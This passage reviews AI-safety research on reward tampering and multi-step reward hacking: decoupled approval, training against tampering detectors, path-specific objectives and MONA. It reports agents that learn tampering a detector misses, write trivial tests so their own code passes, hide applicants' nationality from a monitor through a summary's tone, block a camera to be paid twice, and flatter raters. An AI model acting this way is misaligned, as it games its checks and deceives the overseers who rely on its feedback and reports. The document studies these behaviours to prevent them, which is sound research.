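| Decoupled Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient from approval of its own actions | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard RL with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The decoupled policy gradient tampered no more often than the agent with secure rewards. Decoupled Q-learning tampered twice as often as that agent, perhaps because the correction works less well in a neural network, which can't adjust the value of one action without affecting others.

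Much of the improvement over standard RL came before any decoupling. The agents that learned from approval of their own actions had no reason to set up an opportunity to tamper later, since each step counted separately. They tampered only when they came across the blocks on the way to the apples. One agent gathered apples until it met a register, threw it to get high feedback, and then went back to the task. Researchers have since applied one-step optimization to language models. In a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, David Lindner explains that under this method, a future reward no longer reinforces the current action.

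Decoupling removed the remaining incentive to tamper when the blocks were within reach. For the policy gradient, it cut tampering from 18% to 6%. That drop is much larger than the variation between the two copies of each agent, which was less than 3% for all agents except standard RL. Return rose from 13.4 to 13.7, but this gain is too small to mean much because returns varied by up to 1. Two copies is also a very small sample, and the standard RL figure is even less certain because its tampering rate varied by 20% between copies.

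A simpler task, in which the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones, gave no evidence that decoupling helps. Standard RL tampered in 68% of episodes, while every agent that learned from approval tampered in only 1% to 3%, whether or not it was decoupled. In this task, the network that supplied the ratings had learned to avoid tampering from a penalty based on the true and observed rewards. If the agent optimizes one step at a time, a supervisor who recognizes tampering and disapproves of it may be enough without decoupling.

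Uesato and colleagues also trained agents to imitate a demonstrator. With secure feedback, these agents did well, tampering in 8% of episodes and earning a return of 14.0. When the demonstrations passed through the blocks, returns fell to about half or a quarter of that, depending on the method. The register stored each demonstrated action as a number, so a constant offset turned it into a different action. The same offset only adds noise to approval, because it leaves the differences between ratings unchanged. A guarantee against one kind of corruption therefore depends on the kind of feedback the agent receives.

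### Training against a detector

An alternative is to detect tampering and punish it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on labelled examples to estimate the probability of tampering, and subtracted a penalty proportional to that probability from a standard RL agent's reward. They ended the episode if the probability exceeded one half, so that the agent could not tamper further to cancel the penalty.

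In an earlier test on a standard RL agent not used in its training, the detector caught every episode with tampering. When it was added to the agent with secure rewards, that agent's tampering fell from 6% to 2% and its return stayed high.

With feedback stored in the blocks, an agent trained against the detector eventually learned a form of tampering that the detector didn't recognize. It tampered in 84% of episodes, slightly more than the agent with no detector, and its average return was 1.2. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without triggering the detector. Cundy and Gleave later found the same pattern when they used lie detectors to label training data for language models.

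The agent took longer to learn this than the standard agent took to learn ordinary tampering. A designer who looked only at the detector's reports could see tampering appear early in training and then vanish, and conclude that the penalty had worked. Uesato and colleagues suggest that designers could instead use a detector to decide whether to deploy a finished agent. They also recommend combining detection with decoupled approval, so that the penalty discourages the tampering that the detector recognizes and decoupling removes the reward for the rest.

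### What the supervisor has to know

All these guarantees assume that the supervisor's ratings are correct before any corruption. In the experiments they nearly were, because they came from a network trained on the true rewards. No such network exists for a task that needs human judgment. If people mistakenly approve of an action that tampers with feedback, decoupled approval will teach the agent to take it, since the method protects ratings from corruption but not from human error.

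Decoupling makes the supervisor's task harder. When asked about an action that nobody took, she has to imagine the result instead of watching it happen. She also has to judge the action's long-term consequences, because the agent doesn't consider them. This is hard for motor commands to a robot's joints and easier for an instruction such as "go to the kitchen".

But larger actions also create a new opportunity for tampering, because a single instruction can start a long series of movements, some of which might corrupt the feedback. One-step optimization alone doesn't prevent this, since the whole series counts as one step. The more an agent can do in a single action, the more important it is to rate an independently drawn action.

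Ratings that suit a perfect agent can also be wrong for a real one. The network in the experiments estimated an action's value assuming the agent played well afterwards. It might therefore give a high rating to a path along a cliff, although that path is a poor choice for an agent that still stumbles. Uesato and colleagues say the ratings should ideally reflect the agent's present ability, so the supervisor would have to revise them as the agent learns.

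The amount of feedback is another obstacle. Most agents trained for about 100 million steps, with one rating per step. A person giving one rating per second without a break would need more than three years to supply that many. Uesato and colleagues did not try to reduce this number, and they note that earlier systems learned a simple Atari game and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. Nobody has shown that decoupled approval can work with so little.

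*Concrete approval-directed agents* proposes that AI assistants help the operator find flaws in a proposed action. This depends on three hopes: that AI systems can explain their proposals nearly as well as they can make them, that a person with such help can judge the explanations, and that no proposal can undermine the judging process. Christiano had earlier suggested passing proposals through a slightly less intelligent filter before the operator saw them. He withdrew the idea because the more capable algorithms might implicitly communicate with the filter, in which case its lower intelligence would be no safeguard.

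### When tampering favours itself

Uesato and colleagues think their assumption about corruption is too strong for many real settings. It fails if an action raises only the ratings of queries about that action. Suppose tampering still adds 10, but only to the ratings of queries about tampering. In the two-action problem, queries about working then receive 1. Queries about tampering receive 10 if the agent has just tampered and 0 otherwise, which averages 10p. Tampering therefore has the higher average rating if p exceeds 0.1.

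An agent that begins below this threshold learns to tamper less as training continues, while one that begins above it learns to tamper more. With a bonus of 1,000 instead of 10, the threshold is 0.001, which an agent could exceed by trying actions at random. Decoupling still helps, because an agent that asked about its own actions would favour tampering from the start. But the protection now depends on how rare tampering is and how strongly it can affect the feedback, so it no longer holds at every level of capability.

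Uesato and colleagues suspect that something like this explains their results in REALab, where the assumption doesn't strictly hold either. They suggest one could prove a weaker guarantee for agents that seldom choose such self-favouring actions, but leave that to future work.

Some other violations do less damage. If tampering replaces every answer with the same constant, the agent learns nothing from the steps where it tampers, but honest answers at the remaining steps still favour working. If tampering reverses the supervisor's preferences, the answers still favour working on average as long as the agent tampers less than half the time. Both results follow from the same averaging as before. An agent that always tampered would learn nothing useful in either case.

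A query can also corrupt the feedback by influencing the supervisor who answers it. Christiano considers the possibility of a proposal so manipulative that looking at it compromises the operator's judgment. If describing an action is enough to add 10 to its rating, queries about it receive the extra 10 even if the agent never takes it, so decoupling gives no protection. The causal graph has no arrow from the query to the supervisor's state of mind. That omission could hardly matter in REALab, where each query was a choice from a short list of movements and a neural network rated it. It would matter much more for an agent that writes its proposals in natural language and sends them to a person.

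The theory also doesn't establish how a neural network will generalize, so an agent that never gained from tampering during training may still tamper in situations that training didn't cover.

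## Can one route of influence be cut from the objective?

Decoupled approval works when corruption raises every rating by the same amount. Flattery violates that condition because a flattering answer improves the rater's mood and so raises its own rating. Farquhar and colleagues address such cases with a path-specific objective, which excludes from the score any effect that passes through a delicate variable, such as the rater's mood.

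### Delicate states

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the state delicate if it is both subtle and manipulable, and robust otherwise. A part is subtle if designers find it hard to specify a reward for it, and manipulable if an agent can easily do harm by acting on it deliberately.

A reward for a delicate variable may be hard to specify for several reasons. Perhaps nobody is entitled to rank the variable's possible values, as with a user's political views, or the designers have a ranking but don't trust themselves to write it down. The law may forbid an agent to pursue a particular value, such as a higher market price for an asset it trades. The reward may also be impossible to enforce. If the delicate variable is the program that computes the reward, a modified program may no longer punish the agent for modifying it. Reward tampering is therefore a special case of this problem.

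Leaving the delicate variable out of the reward function isn't enough to remove the incentive to influence it. If that variable is the rater's mood, for example, flattery could still raise the agent's reward, because a rater in a better mood might set easier tasks.

### Counting only some of an action's effects

The method uses Judea Pearl's 2001 idea for separating the effects of a cause. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision can affect test results directly, since students can study the recording, and also through attendance. The effect through attendance is how results would change if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. The direct effect is how results would change if the lecture went online but attendance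 did not change.

A path-specific objective uses the second kind of comparison. Let a be a candidate action, ā a baseline action, and Z(ā) the value the delicate variable would take after the baseline action. For a single decision with utility U,

path-specific effect of a = U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā, Z(ā)).

The last term is the same for every candidate, so the agent only has to maximize the first. If chance also affects the delicate variable, Z(ā) has a probability distribution, which Farquhar and colleagues call its natural distribution. The agent then maximizes the average over that distribution.

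Suppose an assistant's score is the quality of its help plus the rater's mood, and the rater's baseline mood is 0.

| Reply | Quality | Rater's mood afterwards | Ordinary score | Score with mood held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain help | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Flattery | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Brusque help | 6 | −9 | −3 | 6 |

The ordinary objective selects flattery. The path-specific objective gives flattery the lowest score of the three options because it gives no credit for improving the rater's mood. But it selects brusque help, which is slightly better than plain help and leaves the rater miserable. Her misery is a side effect of ignoring the agent's effects on her mood, including the harmful ones.

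Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, distinguishes an instrumental control incentive from an impact incentive. An agent has an impact incentive if it tends to influence a variable, whether as a means or as a side effect. In the example, the path-specific objective removes the instrumental control incentive on the rater's mood but not the impact incentive.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, stability. A delicate state is stable if actions that don't aim at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and influences reach them from many directions. The rater's mood in the example isn't stable, so removing the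 incentive to control it doesn't make the agent safe.

### Several steps

When the agent acts repeatedly, it can also influence the delicate variable indirectly. Instead of flattering the rater, it might order flowers for her office. The objective therefore has to ignore two kinds of arrow into the later delicate states, those from the agent's actions and those from the robust state, which includes the flowers. The resulting score for an action a is

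U(π, Z(ā), a),

the total reward if the agent takes a now and follows the policy π afterwards, while the delicate variables take the values they would have had after ā. Training on this score involves a simulation:

1. From the current state, the designers' model predicts how the delicate variable would develop under the baseline.
2. The simulation then runs the candidate action and the later actions, but overwrites the delicate variable with the predicted values at every step.
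3. The total reward in this altered simulation is the score that training increases.
4. The agent acts in the real environment, where the delicate variable changes as usual, and the next prediction starts from the state that results.

In the altered model, no directed path leads from the agent's action to the delicate variable. The agent therefore has no instrumental goal to control that variable, by the graphical criterion of Everitt and colleagues. The standard RL objective is the special case in which step 2 uses the values that the agent's own behaviour would produce.

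The designers can make the prediction in step 1 in three ways. A policy baseline simulates a trusted policy, much like the safe policy behind a counterfactual reward function. A state baseline uses a rule for how the variable normally develops, such as the way a person's tastes usually drift over a month. A fixed baseline holds the variable at its present value, which is reasonable if it changes little by itself. Current-RF optimization uses a fixed baseline, with the reward function as the delicate variable. In all three cases, the prediction must not depend on anything the current action affects, or the path the designers removed would reappear.

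Farquhar and colleagues also classify decoupled approval as a policy baseline, with the agent's own policy as the trusted one. They point out that all these designs rely on an unstated assumption of stability. This assumption is easier to defend for a reward function on an isolated computer than for a person.

### Ice cream and recommendations

Farquhar and colleagues' first test is a tiny environment in which an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way earns 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. The agent can push the person into the water and take it. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and hold it at its present value. They also calculate a corrected reward, hidden from both agents, that includes a penalty of 11 for pushing the person.

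| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Average corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Takes the long way, unless it barges by accident and then takes the short way | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent has no incentive to barge, because in its simulation the person stays on the path whatever the agent does. If a random action pushes the person into the river, the next simulation starts with the person there, and the agent uses the open path. Farquhar and colleagues say this flexibility is often desirable. It also lets the agent benefit from harm it caused by accident, and the agent has no instrumental reason to repair that harm.

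The second test uses a simulated recommendation service that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. It has ten types of user and ten types of article, and small neural networks choose which articles to show. A click earns a reward of 1 and makes users of that type more likely to return. Showing users an article also makes them more interested in its topic. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful ones, which favours networks that make their users more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, reasoning that a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. They changed only the score that decides which networks get copied.

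In 100 runs of 2,000 steps each, all three baselines slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. The policy baseline, which simulated random recommendations, did slightly better than the other two. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as intended, and training took less than 15% longer.

Preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations changed them, because users in this simulation always grow more interested in what they see. An accurate system shows people the same topics more often, so it changes their preferences faster, whether or not its objective rewards the change. Farquhar and colleagues say this shows that removing a control incentive doesn't guarantee safety in an unstable environment. They had calculated a corrected reward for the ice cream but couldn't do so here, because they didn't know which changes in preferences would be good.

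### What the simulation has to know

The method requires outcomes that no experiment can produce. The objective should count the money spent on the flowers but not their effect on the rater's mood. To score the purchase, the simulation must include the flowers when it calculates the budget and leave them out when it calculates her mood. A real trial can't do both, so experiments generally can't determine path-specific effects over more than one time step. Farquhar and colleagues note that a simulator can supply the missing outcomes, and that in some cases milder assumptions at least put bounds on them.

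The choice of baseline can also change the result. In the table of replies it made no difference, because a different baseline mood would have added the same amount to every score. But suppose a long answer earns 6 from a patient rater and 2 from an impatient one, while a short answer earns 4 from either. The agent will write long answers if the baseline rater is patient and short ones if she isn't. The designers have to justify their choice of baseline and measure the rater's mood, at least roughly.

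Designers must then decide what belongs in the delicate node. An honest progress report and a reassuring lie both affect an overseer through her beliefs. If the graph has a single node for those beliefs, holding it at its baseline removes the benefit of both lying to her and informing her. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent with a correctly specified goal of human welfare would have no reason to destroy people, but could still gain by making them less likely to override it, which needn't harm anyone. An overseer's readiness to intervene is therefore an obvious candidate for the delicate node, but designers would still want her to change her mind when the agent gives her good evidence.

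*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, 2023) also applies the construction to deception. One of its two algorithms removes the paths that give an agent a reason to deceive. The paper evaluates both algorithms in two simple games, which are small enough for the researcher to write down the whole causal graph.

### When another variable carries the same information

Carey and colleagues had earlier proposed a version of the design that chooses social media posts by predicting what a user would click on if the posts hadn't changed the user's opinions.

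Holtman gives an example of what this can prevent. A system lines up five suggested posts, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. The user clicks on a post about cats with a probability of 50%. They click on a first post about pandas with a probability of only 40%, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they click on every panda post after it. Five panda posts get 5 × 0.4 = 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts get just under 1. If the system's prediction leaves out this change in the user's tastes, the predicted average for five panda posts is only about 0.66 clicks, so the system shows cat posts.

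*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) shows how the design can fail. In its example, a system chooses opponents for new players of a mobile game and earns money when the players buy equipment. A new player who loses to an expert with a flashy, expensive mace concludes that the mace is better than a cheaper longsword, although the two are equally good. The designers want to remove the incentive to create this false belief, so they have the system predict purchases as though the player's ranking of the weapons hadn't changed.

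But a player who watches an expert use a mace also learns how to fight with one. In the system's data, the players who overrate the mace are exactly those who have learned to use it, so overrating and skill explain their purchases equally well.

| What the system infers | Predicted purchase if the player's ranking stays the same | Opponent it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Players buy the mace because they overrate it | Longsword | Either, or the one with the longsword |
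| Players buy the mace because they know how to use it | Mace | The one with the mace |

Under the second explanation, the system behaves exactly as it did before the designers intervened, because it uses the player's skill as a proxy for the belief it was supposed to ignore. The data can't correct the mistake, because hardly anyone learns to use the mace without also overrating it. Rare exceptions may make matters worse. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The system might then base its treatment of every player on this one customer.

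In the comments on the post, a member of the group that defined these incentives agreed that side effects on a variable remain possible, especially when the variable is correlated with the utility. The group renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong replied that the danger goes beyond side effects, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

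The graphical theorem still holds despite this objection, because it describes an agent that optimizes in the altered model with the correct probabilities for what would happen there. The objection is about whether a system can learn those probabilities from real data. In their later overview of incentives, Everitt and colleagues still list a formal understanding of proxies as an important open question.

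Holtman suggests holding the player's knowledge at its original value too. But each variable the designers hold fixed makes the system worse at its job, and he remarks that if they fix enough of them, they might as well choose opponents at random. Carey and colleagues suggested avoiding the problem by training the prediction model on users who have each seen only one post. Holtman thinks this would work for recommendations, but it would severely limit the usable data.

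### Penalizing change instead

A designer worried about the brusque assistant could penalize it for changing the rater's mood. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* describes such penalties, called impact measures, as a very different approach to manipulation. If the score is quality minus the size of any change in mood, plain help gets 5, flattery gets 3 − 4 = −1, and brusque help gets 6 − 9 = −3. The assistant now chooses plain help, which is better than either of the earlier results.

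The penalty makes the utility depend on the rater's mood again. This restores the path from the action through her mood to the utility, which may give the assistant an incentive to control her mood. Suppose a friend is about to visit her and will raise her mood by 4. The visit would lose the assistant 4 points, so it would give up nearly 4 points of quality to keep the friend away. A strict rule against any change in mood would have the same effect. Under the path-specific objective, the assistant would gain nothing by interfering.

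The designers can avoid this result by comparing her mood with what it would have been without the assistant. The visit then adds no penalty, since it would have happened anyway. But an assistant that has upset her can still reduce its penalty by manipulating her back to the expected mood, whether or not she has good reason to be upset.

Kanwal and Tran propose a limit of this second kind for people's preferences. It caps how far preferences can shift from where they would be under a baseline policy, both in any single step and in total over time. The right baseline depends on the setting. For an educational system, it might be a human tutor. Unlike a path-specific objective, the cap also covers accidental influence, so it would have restrained the recommendation service whose users' preferences drifted regardless of what it showed them. But within the cap, a system can still score higher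 on its objective by influencing preferences, unless the objective also excludes that gain.

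## Does one-step optimization stop tampering that takes several steps?

A path-specific objective excludes only the routes of influence that its designers have identified. They may not know how an agent could corrupt its reward, especially if it prepares the corruption at one step and benefits at a later one. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that removes the benefit of such preparation without anyone having to recognize it.

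MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The optimization is myopic because the agent learns one step at a time, like the REALab agents that learned from approval of their own actions. The foresight again comes from an overseer's approval, but MONA also gives the agent an ordinary reward for immediate results.

It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy earns a high total reward and has at least two steps that are each necessary but not enough on their own. This includes tampering spread over several steps, as well as multi-step strategies that exploit a flawed reward function without changing it.

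### Which paths still count

Ordinary RL trains an agent in state s to choose the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards.

MONA trains it to maximize

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. The agent still acts through whole episodes. Afterwards, the training program cuts the record into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and updates the policy as though each step had been a complete episode.

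The table shows how this affects the first action in a two-step episode, if both methods use the same rewards and approval.

| Path from the first action | Ordinary RL | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ → S₂ → immediate reward for A₁ | Counts | Counts |
| A₁ → S₂ → approval of A₁ | Counts | Counts |
| A₁ → S₂ → S₃ → immediate reward for A₂ | Counts | Doesn't count |
| A₁ → S₂ → S₃ → approval of A₂ | Counts | Doesn't count |

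The first action can still change everything later, but the later rewards are no longer utilities for that decision. The theorem on instrumental control incentives therefore implies that the agent may have an incentive to control S₂, its immediate reward, and its present approval, but has no incentive to control anything after that.

In a blog post about MONA, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two sources of foresight. In ordinary RL, foresight comes from optimization, because a late reward reinforces the earlier actions that led to it, even if nobody understands the connection. In MONA, it comes from the reward, because the overseer considers an action's future usefulness when she rates it. Training can still produce long-term plans, as long as she can see at each step why the plan makes sense.

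Rating every step isn't enough to stop tampering that takes several steps. In the AXRP interview, David Lindner says that developers who use "process supervision" for reasoning models typically reward individual steps but still optimize the sum of those rewards. Training can then reinforce an early step because it contributes to tampering that raises later rewards.

### A magnet beside the meter

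Suppose an agent runs a machine, and the agent's reward is the output shown on a meter. At step one, it can repair the machine or attach a magnet to the meter. Neither action earns any immediate reward. At step two, it runs the machine. The true output is 4 units, or 6 after a repair, and the magnet adds 6 to the reading. The overseer expects the repair to add 2 units, so she gives it an approval of 2. She sees no use for a magnet and gives it 0.

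| First action | Approval | Meter reading at step two | True output | Training signal for step one, ordinary RL | Training signal for step one, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the machine | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 2 |
| Attach the magnet | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 |

Ordinary RL teaches the agent to attach the magnet, and MONA teaches it to repair the machine, even though the overseer gave the same ratings in both cases. To prevent the tampering under ordinary RL, she would have to rate the repair more than 4 points above the magnet, which requires some idea of how much reward the magnet will bring. Under MONA, she only has to rate the repair higher than the magnet.

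Now suppose she bases her approval on a program that has learned to predict meter readings. It correctly predicts that the repair will add 2 to the reading and the magnet will add 6. If she uses these numbers as her approval, without knowing what the magnet step prepares for, MONA's training signal is 2 for the repair and 6 for the magnet, and the agent learns to tamper.

### An agent that writes its own tests

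Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. The first two lasted two steps each and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The baseline was ordinary RL with the same feedback.

In the first, the agent solved short programming problems. It began by writing ten tests, and another language model rated whether each test was valid and correct. That model was not told to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The agent then wrote the program and received a reward equal to the fraction of its own tests that the program passed, minus a penalty for length. A separate set of tests, not used in training, measured whether the programs worked.

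The ordinary RL agent cheated consistently after about 500 training steps. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote a program that returned its input unchanged and repeated the same test ten times, using an already sorted list. Later in training, it switched to programs that returned a constant. It scored well on its own tests but badly on the separate ones. Compared with this agent, the MONA agent had lower scores on its own tests and higher scores on the separate ones. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times and plotted the scores over training, but did not report an overall rate of hacking.

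The model already solved such problems too well for training to improve it, so the researchers had to weaken it for this experiment by telling it that it was a bad programmer. They think this affected its learning in subtle ways.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that if the rater cares only about correctness, ten trivial tests deserve full marks, so MONA gives the agent no reason to write better ones. Lindner agreed that training then wouldn't push the model either way, and the outcome would depend on what the model already tended to do. He thinks the method worked mainly because the rater also slightly favoured thorough tests, as a person might. The team did not try a rater that judged correctness alone. MONA therefore needs either an overseer who at least slightly prefers the honest first step or a model that already tends to take it, but the overseer doesn't have to be able to detect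 the hack.

### Nationality hidden in a summary

In the second environment, the agent summarized a loan application, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. They wanted decisions that ignored nationality. A monitor, also a language model, penalized summaries that hinted at nationality.

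A correct decision earned 1 and an incorrect one lost 1. An agent that ignored nationality could be right at most 70% of the time, for an average score of 0.4. In five runs, MONA came close to this limit. Ordinary RL exceeded it and approached the perfect score of 1, although the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1.

To find the reason, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary RL agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. One applicant, a teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent described her finances favourably when she was listed as Welsh, but warned that she had almost no disposable income when she was listed as English.

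Something other than the monitor may have led the agent to use a code. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still hid nationality in the tone. They suspect that the model already avoided the subject before this training began.

To check whether the hack took two coordinated steps, they also gave the summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in training, the copy decided nearly as well as the agent, so a slanted summary was enough to steer any similar model. Later the agent did better than the copy, which suggests it had learned to interpret its own signals.

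MONA never rewards a summary for the decision that follows, so it doesn't reinforce either version. But it rewards the second step for using any clue to nationality that the summary happens to contain. Lindner suspects that stronger training might teach the agent to exploit these clues.

### Blocking the camera

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, comes closest to tampering in the strict sense. On a four-by-four grid, the agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 for each box that falls in and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can push both into the hole and earn the reward twice.

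Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that does the task as intended. An action received high approval if it led to a state from which that policy would do well. With PPO, a common RL algorithm for neural networks, ordinary training led to camera-blocking and MONA led to the intended behaviour, averaged over ten runs of each. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the data Farquhar and colleagues released, and a new test in which the approval came from a small learned model instead of the correct policy.

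| Training method | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, approval from the correct policy | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval (best short run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows aren't an independent replication, because Heath did not train those agents again. The last row gives little evidence about safety, because that agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Most of his results also come from a single run. It is still unknown whether learned approval can produce an agent that is both competent and honest in this setting.

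In this small world, at least, MONA also works on an agent that already knows the hack. Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA replaced this habit with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took from scratch. MONA therefore works here by changing what training reinforces, not just by steering the agent towards good behaviour early on so that it never discovers the hack.

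The team also varied the horizon, the number of steps over which the agent optimizes. MONA uses one step, while ordinary RL uses the whole episode. Longer horizons made hacking more common. When random noise made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but it could often do so without hacking at an intermediate horizon. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task, but it avoided hacking better than with very noisy approval.

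An experiment in a planned fourth environment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary RL to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways to coordinate but never settled on one, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

### When approval depends on results

The forecasting program in the magnet example was harmful because it brought the later reward back into the agent's objective through the approval. Farquhar and colleagues produced the same effect in the loan environment. To rate a summary, they gave it to a frozen copy of the model and used the quality of the copy's decision as the approval. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries so that nationality would influence the copy's decisions without the copy detecting this. One-step optimization stops an agent from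 coordinating with itself at later steps, but the agent can still coordinate with whoever produces the outcome on which its approval is based.

They arrange the possible sources of approval roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer decides what to approve | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| She predicts whether the action would help her finish the task herself | She rejects good steps that she couldn't follow up |
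| She predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | She can misjudge it |
| She asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| She finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the score | The agent's action can nudge her into completing a hack |
| She lets the agent finish in a simulator and uses the score | It removes only hacks that depend on something the simulator lacks |
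| She lets the agent finish in reality and uses the score | This is ordinary RL |

The blog post includes prediction markets among the acceptable sources. A reader objected that traders might correctly bet on a good score without understanding how it would come about, and a team member agreed that individual people would then no longer understand the agent's strategy.

Even an overseer who uses only her own judgment can make this mistake. Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that a person who approves of an action has usually imagined where it leads, and may be fooled by the imagined outcome just as she would be by the real one. Filan developed this objection in the interview. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high score has no reason to approve the preparatory step, and one who understands the whole scheme will reject it. The danger arises when she foresees the score but not how the agent will get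 it. She might, for example, approve of a new company because its plan promises large profits, without noticing that the profits depend on fraud.

Lindner accepts that MONA would fail in such a case. He thinks it is less likely than either of the other two, because someone who can predict the outcome that well will usually notice what is wrong with the steps leading to it. That seems plausible if she works through the plan herself, but much less so if she relies on a forecast she can't inspect. He says the team has no general method for designing approval that avoids the problem.

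### Plans that nobody would approve

An agent that follows only plans its overseer can appreciate will miss good plans that the overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues' example is "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later considered it brilliant. Ordinary RL could discover the move because winning at Go is an exact measure of success. A MONA agent would probably not have learned it from human approval.

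Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks this example overstates the drawback. The commentators found the move strange, but they took it seriously once they saw it. He thinks some openings discovered by Go programs are a harder test, because a person may have to play out ten moves before seeing that the first was sound. He suggested training a Go program on the judgment of a good amateur to see how far it could surpass that player.

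Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward on average as an expert, if the approval for each action equals the later reward the expert would expect to earn after it. The agent can do better than the expert because it compares all the available actions by the expert's standard, including ones the expert wouldn't have thought of. Lindner, for example, finds it much easier to recognize a good research proposal than to write one.

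If the overseer's approval reflects the best possible later rewards, MONA finds the policy that earns the most reward overall. Ordinary RL aims for the same policy, so if the reward function can be hacked, an overseer who perfectly predicts later rewards will lead the agent to hack it. Her foresight improves the agent only if she predicts what people want, rather than just how much reward the agent will get.

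### How much fits into one step?

MONA doesn't remove the incentive to mislead the overseer within a single step. A chatbot can still earn approval by telling her what she wants to hear, and an action can corrupt its own rating, which is the problem decoupled approval addresses. In the programming task, some agents wrote programs that listed each test's input and returned the expected answer. This hack needed only one step, and the penalty for long programs limited it.

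Farquhar and colleagues argue that one-step hacks are easier to detect and less dangerous, because a single step gives the agent fewer options and less time to reach situations that people don't understand. This argument depends on the size of the step. If the agent could attach the magnet and run the machine within one step, MONA would give that step a signal of 10 and a signal of 8 to repairing and running the machine, as ordinary RL does.

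A chatbot's natural step is one reply, but an agent that works on a research project all day has no obvious equivalent. Lindner suggests stopping it after, say, an hour to judge whether its approach is good. He would make the step as long as possible without letting the agent cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo within it. Finding that length would require analyzing possible threats and testing how well overseers judge work of different lengths. It may also need to be shorter for faster agents.

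In a variant of Camera Dropbox, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer its horizon could be before it learned to hack. Designers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps the easiest hack takes, so they would have to choose a cautiously short horizon.

An agent with a shorter horizon can also outperform one with a longer horizon. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best path and earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A short-sighted agent could likewise take the first step of a hack by accident, because that step looks good for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues therefore can't prove that MONA rules out any particular class of hacks, though they consider accidental discovery much less dangerous than a search for hacks.

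### Who should use it?

The Google DeepMind researchers who developed MONA advise against training today's systems with it. They wrote in 2025 that developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct the reward function. When a reader of their blog post asked why companies hadn't adopted MONA to train computer-using agents, a team member replied that there was not yet much serious reward hacking, and that MONA usually lowers the observed reward. The claim that serious reward hacking is rare is already outdated, given how the frontier models tested in 2026 exploited flawed specifications, but MONA would help only with exploits that take several steps.

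Chatbot training often resembles one-step optimization already. Lindner notes that when developers train chatbots on human ratings, they typically optimize one response at a time. The choice between optimizing over one step or several matters more when they train agents to carry out long tasks and reward the final result.

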